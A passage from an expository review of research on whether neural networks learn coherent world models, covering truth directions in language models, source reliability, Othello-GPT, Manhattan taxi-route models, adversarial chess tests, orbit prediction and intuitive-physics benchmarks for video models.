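Here $e_x$ represents the subject, and $u_y$ makes the network more likely to predict the answer $y$. The network has memorized that $g(x)$ is the right answer for $x$, and that $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. The other letters are positive strengths. If they all equal 1, the contributions of France and Paris cancel out completely:

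$$-e_{\text{France}}+u_{\text{Paris}}+e_{\text{France}}-u_{\text{Paris}}=0.$$

If the text gives Rome as the capital instead, nothing cancels, and four terms remain:

$$-e_{\text{France}}+u_{\text{Paris}}+e_{\text{Italy}}-u_{\text{Rome}}.$$

This remainder affects the next prediction through a step called normalization, which rescales the network's vector to a fixed length. When the network predicts Churchill's nationality, the vector contains a term for "British". If the first statement was false, the remainder lengthens the vector, so rescaling leaves the "British" term smaller than it would be after a true statement, which leaves no remainder. With all strengths equal to 1, and leaving out the signals that mark word positions, the score for "British" is 0.447 after "Paris" and 0.333 after "Rome". In the false case, the leftover "Paris" term also scores 0.333, so "British" no longer scores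 higher than "Paris". This lowers the loss, because the second answer in a false text is random.

Normalization also makes truth easy to read from the network's activity. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a flat boundary can separate vectors for true statements from vectors for false ones only after normalization. Researchers call the direction across that boundary a truth direction, or a linear truth encoding.

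The network learned this in two phases. With 99% of the texts correct, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples. By then it predicted the correct second answer with near certainty, even after a false first statement. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false statements. A delay makes sense, because a network can't check a statement against a fact it hasn't learned, and with so few false texts, checking would improve its predictions only slightly. The direction took longer to appear when 99.9% of the texts were correct, and when all of them were correct, it never appeared in networks whose parameters were all trainable.

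Small language models went through the same two phases when trained on English text that placed true statements next to true ones and false next to false. The researchers also had Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), which was trained on ordinary text, complete sentences about which language someone speaks. Putting false sentences before these instead of true ones made the correct answer up to about 4.5 times less likely. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on true and false sentences, and added it to the model's activity during the task. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

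So Llama's predictions depend on something that distinguishes these true sentences from false ones, but the model may not have learned this the way the one-layer network did. A model that only continues the pattern in its prompt would also make more errors after reading errors, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their small network only as a proof of concept.

A truth direction may also track what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models example claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury is longer than its year". During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what sounded true, without steadily improving.

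### Types of author

A model could also learn about truth from who seems to be writing. No author is right about everything, but reliable authors may share traits such as a formal style. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group such authors into a "persona" and expect authors who fit it to be reliable on new topics too.

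In one experiment, researchers trained a model on equations that invented authors wrote using made-up operators. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition for one author and subtraction for another, and the researchers chose one at random to be the "true" meaning. Four of the invented authors never used one of the operators in the training data, and the researchers checked how the model predicted they would use it.

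When the other authors in the data were either mostly truthful or mostly untruthful about every operator, the model expected a truthful author to be truthful about the new operator too. When each of the other authors was truthful about some operators and not others, there was no clear pattern, and the model even expected the most truthful author to use the false meaning.

When there were distinct types of author, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever type wrote the text. The researchers conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author. Its answers are therefore consistent for each author, but it does not assign each operator a single meaning. The experiment also gives truth no special role, because the researchers chose the "true" meanings at random and swapping the "true" and "false"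 labels would not change the text the model receives.

Results from a real language model are harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead reduced it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it.

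However, "no" is often the right answer to questions of this kind, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Alpaca had also been through post-training, so the result can't show what prediction training does by itself. Ravfogel and colleagues' networks are cleaner evidence that a model can learn to track truth from prediction alone, and they learned to do so without clues from writing style.

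### Learning which sources to trust

A model could predict better by giving more weight to new claims from sources that have been reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found that training can produce this behavior. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions of these aliases and, separately, questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

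The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. Afterward, the model answered questions about a new alias more accurately if its definition had the reliable tag. This second stage did not reward the difference, and the training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition.

The effect was small, and it was weak in a network trained from scratch. The researchers don't fully understand it. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from definitions with the reliable tag.

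Reliability in these experiments means agreement with the rest of the data, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Formality is Favored*. They trained a Llama 2 model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, so neither version of a biography was true. When a newspaper-style biography conflicted with one in the style of a novel, the model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability 63.9% of the time. The researchers then added plain biographies of some of the people, most of which agreed with the novel-style versions. After this, the model favored the novel style, even for people without added biographies.

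Most pretraining text doesn't come with ratings of its sources, but developers can add labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model given each document's web address did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels rating each document's quality had no noticeable effect on training speed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that addresses help mainly by showing which documents come from the same source. Perhaps a model can then learn what each source is like without being given ratings. Both papers measured general performance, though, so they don't show that the labels made models more consistent.

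Chatbots that have finished training make little use of a source's reliability when they read new claims. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular news site gave a different figure. The site's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models changed their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much effect, but that was still small. Larger and newer models were no better at taking reliability into account, though the newest one tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

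In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved toward a suggested answer even when the prompt gave its source's accuracy as 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. These failures may reflect how models use their knowledge more than what they have learned. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that instructions such as rating the source first improved judgments in some respects. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text associate news outlets with credibility levels that roughly match a professional rating.

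### Which falsehoods training works against

A falsehood raises a model's loss when it makes other text harder to predict. Scattered errors do this because the model can't predict from a problem which error will follow. A model can also lower its loss by detecting the first of several false statements that tend to appear together, or by learning less from sources that often disagree with the rest of the text. These patterns push a model toward whatever most of its training text agrees on, which is often but not always true.

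Training puts little pressure on a model to discard a false account that is consistent, common and easy to recognize. A model can retain both the flat-earthers' and the geographers' accounts of the Earth's shape, since nothing in the loss requires it to discard either one.

The pressure might be stronger if a false claim conflicts with other facts in the same text. Krestnikov tested this by adding checks from other areas of mathematics to problems with a consistent false rule. With the checks, the correct solution won 70.9% of pairs in the smallest model, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov measured only pairwise wins, so these figures may overstate the effect. If the effect is real, training should work against flat-earth claims mainly where they appear alongside facts they can't explain, such as flight times in the southern hemisphere. Flat-earthers may rarely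 write about such facts.

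## Experiments with games, streets and orbits

Researchers have also trained models on data without contradictions, where every sequence obeys one set of rules that they know exactly, such as the rules of a board game or the layout of a city's streets. They train a network from scratch to predict the next step without showing it the rules, then test whether it has learned them. Because each step is a move or a turn, next-token prediction and action prediction are the same task here.

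These experiments also allow a strict test of coherence. Two different openings can lead to the same position, and a model whose predictions depend on a single representation of the board should make the same predictions after both.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on transcripts that list only the square played at each turn. The transcripts don't show the board or which squares are neighbors.

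After a network trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe read an untrained network. Linear probes, which only weigh and add up the activity, misclassified at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did worse because Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to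 the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. A linear probe trained to label discs that way can read the board too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

A probe may read information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed that information. They adjusted the internal activity until the probe's output showed, for example, a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions wrongly included or left out 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 against 2.59), so the network can't have learned those responses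 from examples.

The board representation therefore affects Othello-GPT's moves, but the network may not compute it with a single general method. The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network works out the board using many separate rules, each for a small part of it. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds the player's own, then the disc on B4 flips. A person would apply one general rule everywhere on the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a general method, and a commenter argued that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

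This fits the usual description, repeated in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Local rules could do the updating, but the resulting board would be coherent only if the rules were consistent with each other.

### Why legal moves are a weak test

A model can almost always predict legal moves without representing the game at all. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a variant of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the grid. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold between 0 and 1,000 discs, and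 the share of positions in which no column is full is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx 0.993.$$

The model's prediction is therefore legal in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves in every position. A model that gets nearly all of the moves right can still be far from recovering the rules, because two different positions can allow the same moves for many turns. Suppose two grids are identical except that one has five free places in the first column and the other has six. Both allow the same moves until five more discs have been dropped into that column.

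The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. They count a model as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above some threshold, such as 0.01. A model passes their compression test if it allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state.

The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but break the rules after the second, and do so only at their last step. Let $\hat B$ be the corresponding set according to the model. The test gives two scores:

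$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{members of }B\text{ that the model allows only after the first history}}{\text{all members of }B},$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{members of }\hat B\text{ that are legal only after the first history}}{\text{all members of }\hat B}.$$

The Connect-4 model passes every compression test because it allows every move in every position, but its distinction recall is 0. Compression measures a kind of coherence, since a model that fails makes conflicting predictions about the same position. Distinction is closer to a measure of accuracy.

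### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models of Manhattan's streets. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained the start, the destination and then a list of directions, such as north or southwest. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third on random routes.

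All three models scored very well on the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The models did much worse on the new tests. The last three columns of the table come from a test in which the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether the taxi still reached its destination legally.

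| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the map from the random-route model had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't seem to explain these flaws.

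The first two models' low compression scores are stronger evidence against them than their low distinction recall. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would fail to allow many legal continuations, which would lower its recall. But it would pass the compression test, because the shortest way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

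Random routes probably help because they include what happens after inefficient turns, which shortest routes leave out. The random-route data also contained far more text, but quantity alone can't explain the result, because the second dataset was 14 times the size of the first and gave no better compression. Othello showed a similar pattern, in that an Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

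### A good map that the model misreads

A model can have an accurate map and still give bad directions if it loses track of its position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this happened to the random-route model. They found a pattern of internal activity for each intersection, and these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

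To test whether the model uses these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that leads from that intersection to the destination, compared with 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections and 0% without an edit. The model also represents streets. Given an intersection and a turn, probes identified the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time, even for intersections left out of the probes' training.

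Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap between the patterns. The network stores more than 4,500 of them mostly within 244 dimensions, so they can't all be independent. The pattern for the true intersection normally dominates, but it weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurs in the training data. Another intersection's pattern can then dominate, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

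The same problem explains much of the compression result. The researchers checked 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes. The errors came later, as the continuations took the taxi into unfamiliar situations. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct pattern during the tests, the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and the share of rides completed despite hostile detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

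This is strong evidence that incoherent behavior can come from a model with a largely coherent map. It doesn't show that the behavior was coherent, because the correction needed someone who knew the taxi's true position, and scores stayed well below perfect even then. The same defense doesn't work for the models trained on shortest routes, because their internal maps seem to be poor. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections passed the 90% accuracy test.

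### Changing the objective

A standard transformer, the type of network in these experiments, can look back at every earlier token. It therefore doesn't have to keep a compact summary of where it is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add an objective that encourages one. Let $h_t$ be the network's final internal state after token $t$. A second, small network $g$ learns to predict the next internal state from this one and the next token:

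$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,x_{t+1}).$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the real $h_{t+1}$, along with the ordinary log loss. The researchers prove that if both predictions become perfect, $h_t$ contains everything in the history that is useful for predicting the future. This doesn't guarantee coherence, because a complete copy of the history would also satisfy the theorem, and two routes to the same intersection could then produce different internal states.

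The extra objective helped somewhat. On random taxi routes, it raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. With random detours at 75% of turns, the share of valid routes rose from 85% to 95%. A model that predicted several future tokens at once also reached 95%, but its compression score didn't improve. Longer training may matter as much as the objective. Teoh and colleagues trained on the data six times instead of once, and their ordinary next-token model beat the original's scores of 0.50 for compression and 74% for valid routes.

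Beckmann and colleagues also compared this objective with ordinary training in networks of equal size. With the objective, the share of streets that probes could recover rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, which makes sense because streets determine which intersection comes next. Compression rose only from 0.523 to 0.556.

Training a model to predict further ahead can also create false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with a tiny network that learns two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. C and D both lead to E, so learning to reach E from A favored both as the next step from A.

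Zhong and colleagues try to prevent such shortcuts by training each long-range prediction to match the network's internal state after following the real route. On shortest taxi routes, their best version raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid routes with 1% detours from 69.2% to 73.3%, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. The gains are small compared with the difference between shortest and random routes, so the data seems to matter more than the change in objective.

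### Forcing illegal moves in chess

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) uses a harsher test, in which an opponent looks for a model's mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four objectives. They call a model sound if it never responds to a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one. The opponent plays White, always moves legally, and succeeds if the model makes an illegal move as Black.

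The strongest attacker picks the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets had chosen legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against four of the models trained on next-token prediction. The attacks started from 1,000 openings taken from each model's training data.

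| Training games | White moves at random | White looks for illegal replies |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 10.7% | just under 40% |

Larger datasets made the models harder to beat. The model trained on human games looks much better than the others, but some of its advantage came from staying in familiar positions. It gives most of its probability to a few good moves, which tend to lead to positions like those people reach. When games began with 30 random moves by each player, the strongest attacker succeeded 86.4% of the time. That is still below 97.2%, so the taxi finding that random data is better doesn't fully apply to chess.

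One of the alternative objectives trained models to give every legal move equal probability instead of predicting the move the player made. This removes a problem with ordinary next-token prediction, which does little to teach a model trained on good games to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones. With 10 million random games, however, a randomly moving opponent forced an illegal move 87.4% of the time, up from 67.3%. Many models trained this way also broke down suddenly once a game became longer than any in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity still consider the objective an improvement, presumably because the models held up better in games of normal length.

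### Do chess models use the board that probes find?

Earlier researchers had found that probes could read the board from chess models, along with an estimate of the players' skill. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe reads has little or no effect on the next move. They have several reasons:

- An attacker that chose moves to make the probe misread the board was weak. It beat the next-token model trained on 10 million random games 54.1% of the time, less often than random moves did.
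- Even when this attack worked, the model's illegal move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. For the same model, it would have been legal on that board in only 14.4% of cases. The probe usually had the relevant squares right, and the model moved illegally anyway.
- Training the model to predict moves and the board together hardly made it sounder.
- The changes in internal activity that would most improve the probe's reading were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the move prediction. The average cosine distance was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means a right angle.

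This seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, where editing the model's representation of the board did change the predicted moves. But the studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the model has mostly chosen its move and board information could be left over from earlier computation. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing from the middle of the network onward, and Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position at layer 11 of 48. The chess results are good evidence that a model may not use an accurate board representation at its last layer, but they don't rule out that it used one earlier. Editing the earlier layers of these chess models would test this more directly.

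### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model with an accurate internal state may not use it when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with what they call an inductive bias probe. They give a trained model many small new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, and observe how it generalizes from a few examples.

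In Othello, for instance, a task might assign 0 or 1 at random to each board, so that all move sequences leading to the same board share an answer. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the model's answer for sequence $x$ after training on the small dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the board that the sequence produces. Two quantities measure whether the model generalizes by board:

$$\text{respecting state}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

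$$\text{distinguishing state}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big).$$

On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and 0.624, while the same network without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves did not make the network more likely to generalize by board. The trained models tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

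Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, which has similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. The model also had an accurate map, and the grouping even helped, because confusing two such intersections often does no harm. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the full state.

The best-known experiment of Vafa and colleagues concerns planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' coordinates. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as

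$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The researchers conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules that worked for particular tasks.

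This shows that accurate prediction didn't lead the model to Newton's law, but the test may have been too hard. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed an ellipse, and a model could predict its path from the ellipse without representing any force. The force also depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit, so a model that receives only coordinates may be unable to infer it. The comparison model received the mass directly.

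### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got transformers to represent forces by changing the input and limiting the network's memory. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so it had to learn which bins were close together, and it only partly did. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to its inputs during training, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

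They then varied how many past positions the network could see. By Newton's laws, two are enough for a good prediction over a short time step $\Delta t$:

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a_t(\Delta t)^2.$$

Here $r_t$ is the planet's position and $a_t$ is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The two positions give the planet's speed and direction, so the network only has to work out the acceleration. With a longer record, it can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes trained to read each kind of quantity from the network.

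| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A general-purpose network can learn to represent forces, and the original failure came partly from how the researchers presented the data. But Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Their simulations were also simpler, with one fixed sun whose mass never changed, so the network didn't have to infer any masses. Their evidence comes from probes, which can't show that the network uses the forces it represents.

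Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would work better in situations unlike its training data. But on the orbits they tested, the networks with longer records predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore favored Kepler's account over Newton's.

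## Tests of image and video models with impossible events

Unlike the networks in the orbit experiments, which received each planet's coordinates, most vision models receive only pixels and have to learn from them that the world contains objects. Researchers can't list the true state of an ordinary video as they can for a chess game, so they often use a method from infant research. They show a model something impossible, such as a ball that ceases to exist while behind a screen, and check whether its predictions are less accurate than usual.

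### Why a blur can be the best guess

A masked autoencoder is a network that learns by filling in missing pixels. Its encoder summarizes the visible patches of an image, and its decoder uses the summary to predict the colors of the missing patches. VideoMAEv2, a well-known video version, works on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that span two frames.

If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction for a pixel is the average of the values it might have. Suppose a white ball (value 1) rolls behind a screen on a black background (value 0), and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. If a model draws a sharp ball on one side, its error summed over both sides is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1. If it draws a half-bright ball on both sides, its error is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ every time. The blurred prediction has the lower average error, although no possible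 future contains two faint balls. As with "San York", each part of the prediction is right on average but the parts don't fit together.

With ten possible places instead of two, the blur has an error of 0.9, a sharp guess 1.8, and a picture with no ball 1.0. So if a model can't predict where a small object will reappear, encoding that the object still exists reduces its error only slightly.

### Predicting a summary instead

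V-JEPA, a model from Meta, uses latent prediction. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give its loss as

$$\big\|\,p\big(f(V_{\text{visible}})\big)-\bar f(V_{\text{hidden}})\,\big\|_1,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $\bar f$ is its slowly changing copy, $p$ is the network that makes the prediction, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Early in training, each step moves the copy's parameters 0.2% of the way toward the encoder's. The training program blanks out large areas of the picture for the whole of a three-second clip, so the model can't simply copy the answer from the next frame.

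In the example above, V-JEPA could predict the summary perfectly if the summary included the presence of a ball but not which side it is on. But the summary might not include the ball at all, so researchers have to test whether it does.

### Surprise in infants and models

Psychologists show infants two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible, and measure how long the infants look at each. If they look longer at the impossible scene, this suggests that it violated an expectation. The best-known example is the expectation that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight, which is called object permanence.

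Garrido and colleagues replace looking time with prediction error, which they call surprise. The model receives the first few frames of a short window and predicts the summary of the rest. The researchers measure how far the prediction is from the summary of the real frames. They slide the window along the video and average the errors. The model gets a pair of videos right if its average error is higher for the impossible one, so guessing scores 50%. Researchers can test VideoMAEv2 the same way by measuring its error in pixels.

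Multimodal language models take in video but answer in text, so they can't be scored this way. The researchers instead showed each model both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. A model could fail this test because it can't put what it has learned into words.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple animations, 66% on GRASP, which has animations of more kinds of event, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2 and two language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the original IntPhys of 59% for VideoMAEv2 and 56% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

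### Which expectations V-JEPA learned

The table compares five smaller V-JEPA models, which Garrido and colleagues trained on instructional videos, with 20 untrained networks.

| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish or appear | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects don't vanish or appear | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects don't vanish or appear | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
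| Objects move along unbroken paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects fall off an edge without support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

On GRASP, the models were not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had changed color, passed through another or not reacted to a collision. They also failed InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity, though this may be because of limited memory. Those tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time.

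V-JEPA learned these expectations from relatively little video. The full set of instructional videos lasts about 15 years, but a model trained on only 128 hours of it, repeated many times, still scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys. The kind of video mattered more. Models trained only on short clips of single actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance, although that collection probably adds up to more than 128 hours. It didn't seem to help to always hide the end of each clip in addition to other parts, which trains a model to predict the future.

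### Measuring error in pixels or in summaries

Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting a learned summary of the video is key. However, V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 differ in their training videos as well as their prediction targets. A result from Bordes and colleagues also suggests that part of the gap between the models comes from how researchers measure prediction error.

Cosmos is a video generator that predicts codes for compressed pieces of video, which a decoder turns back into pixels. It scored at chance on IntPhys when its predictions were compared with the real frames in pixels, but about 85% when the codes were compared. Cosmos had evidently learned something about impossible events that did not show in an error summed over every pixel, perhaps because a missing ball changes so few pixels. VideoMAEv2 may also have learned more than its score suggests.

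### Longer occlusions and realistic scenes

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys, scoring 98%. The new benchmark has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with realistic lighting, objects and backgrounds, and often a moving camera. Every scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a brick either blocks a rolling ball's path or doesn't, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. Each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model that always assigns more surprise to the same outcome, whatever the setting, gets one pair right and the other wrong, and scores 50%. The original IntPhys also used sets of four, so such a bias can't explain V-JEPA's score.

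| | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | about 81% |

The models' scores on the main set are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried many settings for each model and reported the best result. On IntPhys 2, people also had the harder task of judging videos one at a time. The human score on the original IntPhys is the average of the results that Garrido and colleagues report for three properties on its private test videos.

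One scene suggests why V-JEPA did so badly. A ball rolls out of sight, and in the impossible version what appears later is wrong. The model's error fell while only the screen was moving and rose when the ball came into view and sped up. But when the ball was due to reappear, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. The model had received frames from before the ball disappeared, but they were almost 200 frames back. This is only one scene, but the best settings for V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 across the benchmark used windows of less than three seconds, which in most videos is too short to include both the disappearance and the reappearance.

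A year later, adding memory to V-JEPA 2 improved its score only slightly. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a small module that stores evidence from early frames and passes it to the predictor. The tested version's score rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, a gain of nine pairs out of 506. On videos with a fixed camera, the module raised the score for detecting changes in an object's properties from 46% to 63%, but that is also a gain of nine pairs, out of 52.

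Training on physical quantities has brought similarly small gains. In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained V-JEPA 2.1 further on video, also having it estimate sensor readings such as a car's speed or the angles of a robot's joints. It then scored 57.8% on 2,048 pairs from GRASP, 2.2 percentage points more than a model trained on the same extra video without sensor data. Garrido and colleagues' 66% on GRASP isn't directly comparable, because they picked the best context length for each property.

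### Whether prediction error measures surprise

A model's error depends on how hard a video is to predict, whether or not anything impossible happens. Comparing matched pairs removes much of this effect. In Garrido and colleagues' tests of object permanence on the private part of IntPhys, the largest V-JEPA got 0.3% of the matched pairs wrong. But when they compared possible and impossible videos across scenes, the possible one had the higher average error 38% of the time. Using each video's highest error instead of its average reduced this to 19%, slightly below people's error rate of 24%.

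Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, propose six checks before anyone calls an error "surprise".

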